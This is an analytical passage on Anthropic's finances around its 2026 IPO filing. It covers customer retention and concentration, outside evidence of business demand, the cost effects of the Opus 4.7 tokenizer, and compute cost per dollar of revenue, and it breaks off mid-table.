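Retention in this example, which excludes the insurer, is $900,000 divided by $100,000, or 900 percent. One of the three original customers has left, and the bank has increased its spending only fivefold. One software company that started small now accounts for more than half of the group's spending.

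A high retention figure is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is winning new customers. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic is keeping small ones, because the calculation weights customers by what they spend. If the invented company had also had 100 subscribers paying $20 a year and all of them had left, its retention would have fallen only from 900 to 882 percent.

Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, attributes the 900 percent figure to customers expanding from small starting points. This seems right, because the comparison begins in the autumn of 2025, when Claude Code had been on general sale for only a few months and many businesses were still trying it out. To repeat the result, the same customers would now have to multiply a much larger bill.

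The 900 percent retention figure suggests that most of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier. Rijo puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 at $1,382 million. If the figure compares that quarter with the same one in 2026, those customers supplied about $12.4 billion of the latest quarter's $17 billion, and newer customers supplied about $4.5 billion. The split would differ if Anthropic measures retention over a longer period or leaves out some customers.

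Outside analysts had expected much less. In June, PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated retention at 140 percent, with an upper limit of 170 percent until the company published more detail. At that limit, existing customers would spend 70 percent more, which would be excellent for an ordinary software company, whose customers mostly pay per user. But a customer that moves from chat to agents can use many times more tokens with the same staff.

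### Outside evidence of business demand

Anthropic supplied all the customer figures above, so outside measurements are a useful check. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited Ramp data in which Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026.

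Card payments are better evidence than survey answers because they show that a business spent money. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of companies, and a count of customers gives a firm that pays $20 the same weight as one that pays $2 million. Purchases through Amazon, Google or Microsoft would probably appear in payment records as part of a cloud bill. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes that way, so Ramp's data could understate how much large companies use Anthropic.

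Anthropic's February announcement cited an analysis estimating that Claude Code wrote 4 percent of all public commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The estimated share had doubled in a month, consistent with the sharp rise in Claude Code's sales at the time. The 4 percent does not translate into revenue, because most companies keep their code private and a commit can be one line or thousands.

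By August, a third measurement was less favorable to Anthropic. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed in the week ending 18 August and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to Sacra. OpenRouter cautions that token volume does not equal spending. A cheap model can process far more tokens than an expensive one and still earn less, and the ranking excludes large companies that buy directly from Anthropic.

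The evidence that companies benefit from AI is weaker than the evidence that they use it. Bain, a consulting firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI "the value didn't arrive". Axios reported that 40 percent of them had cost savings below 10 percent. The survey covered AI in general, and lower costs are only one possible benefit. A company that uses Claude Code to build twice as much software with the same staff might report no savings, though its managers would still have to decide whether the extra software was worth what they paid for the tool.

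### How durable the demand is

An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, up from $10.8 billion at the end of June. The September total equals about 75 days of sales at the third quarter's pace.

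The five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. No single customer supplied more than 10 percent. If the five had about the same share of second-quarter revenue as of first-half revenue, losing two average ones would have removed about $1.3 billion in revenue, more than the quarter's operating profit of $974 million. Profit would have fallen by less than revenue, because Anthropic would have saved some computing costs and fees to partners.

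The company's best answer is that its dependence on its five largest customers is decreasing. Other customers supplied 79 percent of revenue in the third quarter, so the top five supplied 21 percent. Their average over the nine months was 25 percent, which implies about 29 percent in the first half. Their share fell because total revenue grew faster than their combined spending, which rose to about $3.6 billion in the third quarter from an average of $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half.

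Anthropic sells tokens to companies whose products compete with its own. These companies pay Anthropic's price for each token, while Anthropic only has to cover the cost of computing, so they have a strong reason to find another supplier. Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing code, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download and adapt. According to a Forbes report cited by Sacra, Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal.

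Anthropic argues that it gives outside developers the same building blocks it uses for its own applications. That addresses a complaint about access to technology, but not the difference in cost. A stronger argument is that Claude Code gives Anthropic a direct relationship with programmers. If a coding company stops buying Claude, some of its users may subscribe to Claude Code, and Anthropic would then receive their whole payment. Whether Anthropic gains or loses overall depends on how many of those users care which model they use.

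An early investor in Anthropic told Axios in June that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI use as still partly subsidized and says that Anthropic's recent usage limits frustrated many customers. The limits suggest that people wanted more of Claude than their plans allowed, but it is unclear how much they would want at a price that covered the full cost.

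Claude is still a small expense for Anthropic's largest customers. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that these customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in annual expenses would pay less than $10 million a year and could afford to double it. But a manager is more likely to compare the bill with the software or engineering budget, where it would look much larger.

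The company also says that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. This makes Claude easier to justify to a finance department, but it does not necessarily raise Anthropic's revenue. A customer with a fixed budget would do about 67 percent more tasks and pay the same amount. Revenue rises only if the lower cost leads existing customers to spend more or attracts new customers.

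Claude Code had only a short head start over rival coding agents. OpenAI released Codex CLI two months after the Claude Code preview, and a cloud version a month later. In early June 2026 Anthropic still led on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real programming problems. PitchBook lists scores of 69.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Despite that lead, Anthropic's growth slowed after June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes part of the slowdown to OpenAI's impressive Astra model and to users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. This is plausible because many companies use both suppliers and move work between them when a new model comes out. But Mowshowitz also mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer, and the two effects cannot be separated using the revenue figures. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly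 strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is approaching its limit, which would be more worrying for investors.

Run-rate rose to about $81 billion by the end of October, which is evidence against a limit that early. Customers also adopt Anthropic's new models quickly. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September supplied more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. But customers who replace one Claude model with another within months could switch to a competitor's just as easily, so Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to keep its existing revenue.

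Lorica also doubts whether programmers are typical customers. They adopted AI unusually early, and cheaper programming can lead a company to build more software, which uses more tokens. But an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. Sacra mentions that the accounting firm PwC reportedly cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Such a saving could justify a large payment to Anthropic, but once Claude handles every application, the insurer has little reason to buy more tokens unless it finds other work for the agent.

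## Token prices and the Opus 4.7 tokenizer

Anthropic earns most of its revenue by selling tokens, and agents probably explain most of the growth in the number it sells. The number also depends on how its models divide text into tokens. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, divides the same text into more tokens than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic kept the price per token the same, so an unchanged request could cost a customer more.

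### How a tokenizer splits text

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list and gives the model a number for each one. Common words are usually single tokens, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into fragments.

Two tokenizers with different lists can cut the same sentence differently. Anthropic does not publish its lists, so the splits below are invented.

| Invented tokenizer | How it splits the sentence | Tokens |
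|---|---|---|
| Longer pieces | The / shop / charged / sales / tax / twice / . | 7 |
| Shorter pieces | The / shop / charg / ed / sales / tax / tw / ice / . | 9 |

The same sentence becomes 29 percent more tokens with the second tokenizer, so it costs 29 percent more to send at the same price per token.

Shorter pieces can still be useful. A model that reads "charged" as "charg" and "ed" may more easily apply what it learned about "ed" to an unfamiliar verb, but it has more pieces to process, which takes more computing.

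### What Anthropic changed in April 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The model was on sale for 76 of the second quarter's 91 days. It cost $5 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $25 per million output tokens (the text the model writes), the same as Opus 4.6.

In its announcement, Anthropic said that the new tokenizer could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as the previous one from the same input, depending on the type of content. The only reason it gave for the change was that the new tokenizer "improves how the model processes text", and it did not elaborate.

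Anthropic also warned in the announcement of a separate change that could raise bills. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and customers pay for that reasoning as output. A setting called effort controls how much the model reasons. Opus 4.7 reasons more than Opus 4.6 at the higher settings, especially late in long agent tasks, and Anthropic raised the default in Claude Code to a new level called "xhigh". The company said the extra reasoning made the model more reliable on hard problems.

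### Independent measurements

Anthropic offers developers a standalone token counter, so outsiders could test the stated range without seeing the tokenizer. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) compares token counts for the same material in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) adds more documents, tested in June with Sonnet 4.6 as the older model. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports similar measurements by a developer, Abhishek Ray.

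| Content | New count divided by old count | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 1.47 | Ray, in The Decoder |
| Anthropic's standing instructions to Opus 4.7 | 1.46 | Willison |
| A project's instruction file for Claude Code | 1.445 | Ray, in The Decoder |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 1.42 | Willison |
| The same declaration, Spanish | 1.33 | Willison |
| Claude Code content, average | 1.325 | Ray, in The Decoder |
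| A long file of Python code | 1.28 | Willison |
| A 30-page PDF, mostly text | 1.08 | Willison |
| The declaration in Chinese | 1.01 | Willison |

English prose exceeded the top of Anthropic's range in all of these tests except the PDF, while code fell within the range. Chinese hardly changed, apparently because the old tokenizer already used more tokens for Chinese than for English. It split the Chinese declaration into 3,334 tokens and the English one into 2,356, so the Chinese version cost 42 percent more. Under the new tokenizer, the two versions take almost exactly the same number of tokens.

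In Willison's tests, a large screenshot took three times as many tokens on Opus 4.7, but only because the new model accepts images at a higher resolution. A small image took 314 tokens instead of 310.

These are counts of a handful of documents. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, by Summerville, uses more than a million requests sent through OpenRouter. OpenRouter keeps its own count for every request, based on the number of characters, and that method did not change in April. Anthropic's count rose by 32 to 45 percent relative to OpenRouter's, with the largest rises for short requests. This comparison is less direct than Willison's because the texts before and after the change were not identical, but it covers what customers sent.

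Anthropic's later documentation is closer to these results than its April range was. Its *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* puts the typical increase in tokens at about 30 percent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens hold about 555,000 words under the new tokenizer, down from about 750,000 under the old one. This implies a 35 percent increase in tokens, the most Anthropic had originally told customers to expect.

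### From token counts to the cost of a task

A higher count does not translate directly into a higher bill, because the customer pays for a whole task:

**cost of a task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

Anthropic's *Pricing* includes an example of a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. If those were the counts on Opus 4.6, the input would cost $0.25 (50,000 × $5 ÷ 1,000,000) and the output $0.375 (15,000 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000), for a total of $0.625. If the new tokenizer produced 30 percent more tokens for both, the same session on Opus 4.7 would cost about $0.81.

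Three other things affect the result: caching, the effort setting and the number of steps the model needs.

With caching, Anthropic stores text that a customer sends repeatedly and charges a tenth of the input price each time the model reads it again. In Anthropic's example, 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens come from the cache. The table excludes the surcharge for storing text the first time.

| The same coding session | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Change from Opus 4.6 on the same terms |
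|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, no caching | 50,000 | 15,000 | $0.625 | |
| Opus 4.7, no caching | 65,000 | 19,500 | $0.813 | +30% |
| Opus 4.6, 80% of input cached | 50,000 | 15,000 | $0.445 | |
| Opus 4.7, 80% cached | 65,000 | 19,500 | $0.579 | +30% |
| Opus 4.7, 80% cached, a fifth more output | 65,000 | 23,400 | $0.676 | +52% |
| Opus 4.7, 80% cached, a quarter less output | 65,000 | 14,625 | $0.457 | +3% |

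Caching reduces the cost increase in cents, but it reduces the percentage increase only if customers also start to cache a larger share of their text. Summerville correctly emphasizes that most of the extra tokens in long requests were cheap cached ones, 93 percent of them in the longest group. But most of the tokens in such requests were probably cached before the change too.

Output affects a customer's bill much more than input does, because each output token costs five times as much as an input token and fifty times as much as a cached one. At the higher default effort, the additional reasoning could easily add more to the bill than the new tokenizer, though choosing a lower effort setting could cancel most of the increase.

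A better model can also save money by finishing a task in fewer calls. An agent resends its growing record with every model call, so the last calls are the most expensive. The hypothetical bug fix from the section on coding agents took 30 calls and would cost $7.73 at Opus 4.6 prices without caching. If the new tokenizer produced 30 percent more tokens, the same 30 calls would cost $10.04. But if Opus 4.7 needed only 25 calls, a sixth fewer, the cost would fall to $7.56, slightly less than with Opus 4.6.

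Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, brought similar savings. The venture investor Tunguz calculated that it cost 67 percent more per token than the smaller Sonnet model but used 76 percent fewer tokens to reach the same result. A task that cost $1 on Sonnet therefore cost about $0.40 on Opus 4.5.

### What customers actually paid

In Anthropic's own coding test, Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 at every effort level, even with the new tokenizer. But the model worked alone from a single instruction, and Anthropic cautioned that the result might not apply to programmers who go back and forth with Claude. It advised customers to measure their own token use.

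Two companies with access to real usage data found that costs generally rose. Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* studied 17,000 Claude Code users who switched from Opus 4.6 and found that costs rose by 17 percent on average, after adjusting for differences in the type and amount of work. Summerville found that the cost of processing a given amount of text rose by 12 to 27 percent, except in requests below about 2,000 tokens, where it fell by 1.6 percent. Opus 4.7 answered those short requests with 62 percent less text, which more than offset the higher token count.

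Jellyfish's figure is more useful for a customer with a budget, because Summerville measured the cost per unit of text and so missed any savings from Opus 4.7 finishing a task in fewer calls. Neither study shows whether the work was better. Both also depend on people who chose to switch, some of whom may have done so because they had harder problems to solve.

Jellyfish found a smaller increase among people whose use involved more reasoning, and attributed this to input being a smaller part of their bills. This explanation is incomplete, because Summerville saw the same inflation in the model's output. Perhaps Opus 4.7 reasoned more efficiently on some of that work.

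### A price rise without a new price?

Jellyfish wrote that Anthropic had "quietly raised Opus prices" by changing the tokenizer while keeping the price per token the same. Willison had expected Opus 4.7 to be about 40 percent more expensive in practice. Anthropic defines what counts as a token, so if a new tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens, customers pay more for that text even at the same price per token.

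Anthropic published the range in the launch announcement and explained that it would affect token use, so "quietly" is unfair. The critics are otherwise mostly right. Anthropic charged more for processing the same text, and the average Claude Code user in Jellyfish's data paid more after switching.

Anthropic's best defense is that customers buy finished work and that Opus 4.7 does more of it. This is a good argument for customers whose hardest tasks used to fail, but a weak one for a company that summarizes English contracts, which Opus 4.6 may already have done well enough. Such a company could keep using Opus 4.6, which Anthropic still sold at the old price. The new tokenizer also added to Anthropic's own computing costs, because its computers had to process the additional tokens.

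A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan still pays the same price, but the plan's usage limits now cover less text. A limit of a million tokens, for example, would have covered about 750,000 words with the old tokenizer and would cover about 555,000 with the new one. Anthropic could restore the old allowance by raising the limit by about 35 percent, but it would have to pay for the extra computing without receiving more revenue. If it left the limit alone, some subscribers would get less for their money and others would move to a more expensive plan.

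Anthropic did raise limits when it brought the new tokenizer to its cheaper Sonnet line in June. It said it raised them because higher effort levels use more tokens, and it did not mention the tokenizer.

### How much it could have added to second-quarter revenue

The tokenizer could have directly raised revenue only from customers who pay by use. If those customers supplied 80 percent of second-quarter revenue, as they did in the first half, they paid about $9.2 billion.

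To estimate an upper limit, suppose that all of this $9.2 billion came from models with the new tokenizer, that customers sent the same work as they would have otherwise, and that the increase applied to the whole quarter. Suppose also that bills rose by 45 percent, the largest increase in token counts that Summerville found for any size of request. Without the increase, customers would have paid $9.2 billion ÷ 1.45, or about $6.3 billion, so the extra revenue would be about $2.9 billion.

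| Increase in the bill for the same work | Share of usage revenue affected | Extra revenue (derived) | Growth over the first quarter without it (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, Summerville's largest increase in token counts | 100% | $2.9 billion | 84% |
| 27%, Summerville's largest increase in cost | 100% | $2.0 billion | 103% |
| 17%, Jellyfish's average | 100% | $1.3 billion | 116% |
| 17%, Jellyfish's average | 50% | $0.7 billion | 130% |

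Revenue grew by 144 percent. Even on the most extreme assumptions, it would have grown by 84 percent without the new tokenizer, so the change cannot be the main reason for the quarter's growth. It also does not explain why Anthropic beat its May forecast, because investors saw that forecast about a month after Opus 4.7 went on sale, and Anthropic presumably took the new model into account.

The first three rows are certainly too high. Opus 4.7 was not on sale for the first 15 days of the quarter, and some customers kept using older models. The Sonnet line used the old tokenizer until the last day of June, and the Haiku line used it throughout the quarter and beyond. Some customers also have fixed budgets and would have bought fewer tasks once each task cost more. The last row is a more sensible guess, though its 50 percent figure is only an assumption.

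The tokenizer could have had a larger proportional effect on profit than on revenue, because profit was much smaller. At a gross margin of about 73 percent, after payments to partners but before training costs, $0.7 billion of extra revenue would have added about $0.5 billion of profit, roughly half of the quarter's $974 million operating profit. Extra revenue of $1.3 billion would have added about $0.95 billion, nearly all of the operating profit.

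There is good reason to expect much less, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity and limited how much its customers could use. A company that is already selling every token it can produce can't sell more when each task needs more. If its chips can process 100 billion tokens a day, they still process 100 billion after the change, and customers get less work done. The new tokenizer could therefore have added revenue only during hours when Anthropic had spare capacity.

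The published accounts don't include revenue for Opus 4.7 or the number of tokens Anthropic sold in the quarter. Without both figures, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of new customers, longer agent tasks or higher effort settings, because all of them appear as more tokens sold at the listed price.

### Later models and their prices

Anthropic kept the new tokenizer. The Haiku 5.5 guide says Claude 4.7 and all later models use it, including the Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 generations and the more powerful Fable line introduced in June. Willison's documents had almost identical token counts on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7.

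To compare old and new models fairly, the last column below adjusts for the higher token counts. It multiplies each newer model's input price by 1.3, which gives the cost of text that the old tokenizer would have counted as a million tokens. The current prices come from Anthropic's *Models overview* and the pages for individual models.

| Model | List price per million tokens, input / output | Tokenizer | Input price for the same text (derived) |
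|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | old | $5.00 |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | new | $6.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | new | $5.20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3 / $15 | old | $3.00 |
| Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | new | $2.60 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | old | $1.00 |
| Haiku 5.5, requests up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 / $0.50 | new | $0.13 |
| Haiku 5.5, longer requests | $0.50 / $2.50 | new | $0.65 |
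| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | new | $13.00 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | new | $10.40 |

Opus 5.5 is listed at 20 percent less than Opus 4.6 but costs about 4 percent more for the same text. With Sonnet 5, the cost of the same text fell by about 13 percent. Its prices of $2 and $10 were initially introductory, and Anthropic planned to return to $3 and $15 on 1 September. Willison called the planned price "effectively a 30% price increase", but on 10 August Anthropic made the introductory prices permanent.

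Many customers pay less than these prices. Anthropic charges half price for work that does not need an immediate answer and negotiates discounts with large buyers. It has also cut the price of cached input. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists it at $0.20 per million tokens, down from $0.50 on Opus 5, which is a large saving for agents that read the same files dozens of times.

Anthropic reported in its S-1 that Opus 5.5 lowered the cost of a task by about 40 percent, although the list price fell by only 20 percent. The rest of the saving has to come from cheaper cached text or from using fewer tokens.

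Nearly all of these reductions came too late to affect the second quarter. Sonnet 5 went on sale on 30 June, the quarter's last day, and Opus 5.5 followed in the autumn. For most of the quarter, customers who moved to Anthropic's newest Opus model paid the same price per token as before, but were charged for more tokens because of the new tokenizer.

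## Computing cost per dollar of revenue

Anthropic's list prices barely changed during the second quarter, so its profit depended heavily on how much it spent on computing to earn each dollar of revenue. Anthropic reports this spending as compute and infrastructure expense, which covers training, inference and other computing. Dividing this expense by revenue from the same period gives the compute cost per dollar of revenue. A company that spends $50 million on computing and has $100 million in revenue has a compute cost of 50 cents.

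In its S-1, Anthropic uses the inverse, revenue divided by compute expense, and calls it compute efficiency. The company in the example has a compute efficiency of 2. When efficiency is below 1, computing alone costs more than the company's revenue.

### From $2.51 to 48 cents

The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Anthropic had spent 71 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. According to Tully, second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion and compute costs were $5.6 billion, or $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic therefore spent about 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue.

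The 71-cent and 56-cent figures came from investor materials, and the 48-cent figure came from the S-1. They are comparable only if Anthropic measured compute the same way in both. The half-year accounts can be used to check this, because *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total for January to June.

| Step (derived) | Calculation | Result |
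|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter compute | $11.555 billion ÷ 2.08 | $5.56 billion |
| First-quarter compute | $8.945 billion − $5.56 billion | $3.39 billion |
| First-quarter cost per dollar | $3.39 billion ÷ $4.731 billion | 72 cents |

The result is one cent above the Journal's figure, which rounding can explain. The May materials put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, which would give 71 cents. Anthropic therefore seems to have used the same measure in May and October, so the drop from the forecast 56 cents to the actual 48 cents was probably a real improvement.

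The same subtraction works for 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives revenue of $376 million and a compute cost of $2.51 per dollar of revenue for the first quarter. Sacra puts compute expense at $4.381 billion for the first nine months, and Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, puts it at $7.33 billion for the full year.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute expense ($ billion, derived) | Growth in compute over previous quarter | Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Compute efficiency |
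|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.376 | 0.94 | | $2.51 | 0.40 |
| April–June 2025 | 0.787 | 1.39 | 47% | $1.77 | 0.57 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.382 | 2.05 | 47% | $1.48 | 0.68 |
| October–December 2025 | 2.040 | 2.95 | 44% | $1.45 | 0.69 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.731 | 3.39 | 15% | $0.72 | 1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.555 | 5.56 | 64% | $0.48 | 2.08 |

For the last quarter of 2025, Tully gives both 67 cents of sales per dollar of infrastructure costs and an efficiency ratio of 0.69, which should be the same number. The full-year total supports 0.69 ($2.04 billion divided by $2.95 billion). The 67 cents is close to the previous quarter's result, so it may belong to a different period.

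Compute cost per dollar of revenue fell most before the profitable quarter. It halved between the end of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when revenue grew by 132 percent and compute expense by only 15 percent. In the second quarter Anthropic bought much more capacity, but revenue again grew more than twice as fast as compute expense.

If compute had still cost 72 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, Anthropic would have spent $8.3 billion on it and had an operating loss of about $1.8 billion. At the forecast 56 cents, its operating profit would have been about $60 million on the standard measure, instead of $974 million.

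Most of the difference between 56 and 48 cents came from lower spending. Anthropic spent about $550 million less on compute than the forecast implied, which alone would have reduced the cost to 51 cents at the forecast revenue of $10.9 billion. The additional revenue accounts for the other 3 cents. Capacity may have arrived later than planned, or Anthropic may have needed less of it to serve its customers, but the published totals don't show which.

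### How much went to training

Revenue growth alone can lower a company's training cost per dollar of revenue. If training spending stays at $1 billion while revenue doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion, that cost falls from 50 to 25 cents. Inference spending normally grows with sales, so its cost per dollar of revenue falls only if the company serves customers more cheaply or charges them more for the same computing.

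The filed figures reported in the press give a single total for compute, but outsiders have estimated parts of it. An unofficial analysis, *Private Company Research Note*, puts spending on training at $4.1 billion for 2025. That leaves about $3.2 billion of the year's compute for inference and other uses, or 70 cents per dollar of revenue. The analysis also says that inference cost 23 percent more than planned.

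Galileo Research (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's inference margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models, rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent. Over the same period, roughly from the end of 2025 to May 2026, run-rate revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. By that estimate, the cost of inference fell from 62 cents per dollar of revenue to less than 30. The Financial Times' margin of more than 80 percent, before deducting training costs and payments to partners, would put it below 20 cents.

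Applying these margins to the filed totals gives a rough split between inference and other computing. The last two columns cover all other computing, including training runs, research experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

| Basis of the estimate | Period | Inference ($ billion, derived) | Training and other compute ($ billion, derived) | Training and other as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
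| 38% margin, SemiAnalysis | October–December 2025 | 1.26 | 1.68 | 57% |
| 70% margin, SemiAnalysis | April–June 2026 | 3.47 | 2.09 | 38% |
| 80% margin, Financial Times | April–June 2026 | 2.31 | 3.24 | 58% |

The two estimates for the second quarter of 2026 are more than a billion dollars apart, and both margins are minimums, so inference could have cost less than either estimate. The Financial Times figure, published in September, may also describe a later period. Still, on either estimate, training and other compute fell from about 83 cents per dollar of revenue to between 18 and 28 cents, and inference fell from 62 cents to between 20 and 30. The total fell by 97 cents, more than half of it because training and other compute were spread over much more revenue.

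SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's finances from outside the company. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) say that their team builds its estimates from individual products, subscription tiers and types of customer, and that the Journal's reporting on Anthropic's finances confirmed the estimates' accuracy. Their headline forecast for the third quarter held only on the adjusted measure of profit. The estimates are useful for seeing a large change in margins, but they are too rough for a difference of a few cents to mean much.

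### What lowered the ratio

Dario Amodei said at Anthropic's developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter, Fortune (2026) reported in May. "That is the reason we have had difficulties with compute," he said.

Growing tenfold in a year means growing about 78 percent each quarter, and growing 80-fold means roughly tripling each quarter. The revenue in the S-1 did not quite triple in the first quarter. Amodei's number better matches run-rate revenue, which rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion.

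If revenue had grown by 78 percent a quarter from the end of 2025, it would have reached about $6.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's actual compute expense would have been 86 cents per dollar of that revenue. Anthropic would have bought less capacity if it had grown more slowly, so 86 cents overestimates what the ratio would have been. But the comparison shows how much unexpected revenue can lower the ratio when a company has arranged its capacity in advance.

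Unexpected demand cannot be the whole explanation, because chips still have to process the additional tokens. If inference had still cost 62 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, it would have accounted for $2.93 billion of the $3.39 billion Anthropic spent on compute. Spending on training and everything else would have fallen from $1.68 billion to less than half a billion, which is hard to believe just before the release of Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos. If the 38 percent margin is roughly right, Anthropic must have been earning more from each dollar it spent on inference.

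Busier chips could account for some of this. Suppose a company rents chips for $2 million a month and would earn $6.25 million a month if customers used them all the time. If customers use them 40 percent of the time, the company earns $2.5 million and spends 80 cents on chips per dollar of revenue. At 70 percent, it earns almost $4.4 million from the same chips and spends 46 cents per dollar.

Anthropic probably did use its chips more fully in 2026. Its usage limits suggest it had more demand than it could serve, at least at busy times. According to *The Case for Public Capital*, the company would also rather have slightly too little capacity than pay for idle hardware. This evidence is indirect, however, because a company can turn customers away in the afternoon and still have idle chips at night, and outsiders do not have figures for how busy Anthropic's chips are.

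Better software can also make inference cheaper. A chip spends much of its time loading the model's numbers from memory, so it can often answer many requests together for little more than the cost of answering one. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces a million tokens an hour, each million costs $3. If new software raises its output to 2.5 million, each million costs $1.20. Caching the text that agents resend reduces the computation further.

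Anthropic can also move work between Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors, depending on which handles it most cheaply. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with chief financial officer Krishna Rao, presents this flexibility as a lasting advantage. Rao also linked efficiency gains to Anthropic's decision to lower the price of Opus in November 2025, when customers were using the cheaper Sonnet for problems that needed Opus. Rao has an interest in presenting the company as efficient, but compute cost per dollar of revenue fell after the price cut, which supports his account and almost certainly means that Anthropic reduced its unit costs.

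There is much less evidence that Anthropic earned more per token. The list price of Opus stayed the same through the first half of 2026, and the Opus 4.7 tokenizer raised computing costs along with revenue. The Decoder's summary of the forecast mentions the costlier tokenizer alongside the fall to 56 cents, which could suggest that one caused the other. But the tokenizer would have improved the ratio substantially only if the additional tokens were unusually cheap to process.

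A shift toward subscriptions would also have slightly lowered the computing cost per dollar of revenue. PitchBook suggests that, after computing costs, Anthropic might keep only 15 to 25 percent of revenue from heavy users who pay by the token, and more than 60 percent from light subscribers. Subscriptions rose from 17 percent of revenue in 2025 to 20 percent in the first half of 2026. If the margins were 20 percent on pay-by-token revenue and 60 percent on subscriptions, that shift would have saved about one cent per dollar.

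Anthropic could also have moved chips from training to serving customers. The estimates above do not show whether it did, since training and other compute could have fallen to 38 percent of the total or stayed near 58 percent. Rao says that Anthropic keeps some compute for research, which makes a large shift less likely. Spending on training and other uses probably grew in dollars.

Finally, SpaceX gave Anthropic a discount in May and June. Analytics Drift considered this the reason for the projected profit. PitchBook said the discount might explain half of the expected fall from 71 to 56 cents, and credited the rest to fuller use of capacity and more efficient inference. Half of that fall is 7.5 cents, or about $820 million on the forecast revenue. To save that much, Anthropic would have needed a discount of about a third on the $2.5 billion that the two months would have cost at the full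 rate.

Even if Anthropic paid SpaceX nothing in May and June, adding the full $2.5 billion to its second-quarter compute expense would bring the cost to 70 cents per dollar of revenue, still slightly below the first quarter's 72 cents. The discount could easily have made the difference between an operating profit and a loss, but it cannot explain why the cost fell from $1.45 to 72 cents before SpaceX's capacity was available.

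### Why one company has margins of 44 and 80 percent

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering a product. PitchBook calculated in June that Anthropic's gross margin was 29 percent in the first quarter and would be 44 percent in the second. It subtracted compute costs of 71 and 56 cents from each dollar of revenue, counting all compute, including training, as a direct cost. The Financial Times figure that Dina relayed leaves out both training and payments to partners.

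Both margins can come from the same $100 of revenue. The table assumes that inference costs $20, the highest cost consistent with the Financial Times figure, and that partners keep $7, as estimated earlier from the draft prospectus.

| Per $100 of revenue | May forecast | Second-quarter result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 |
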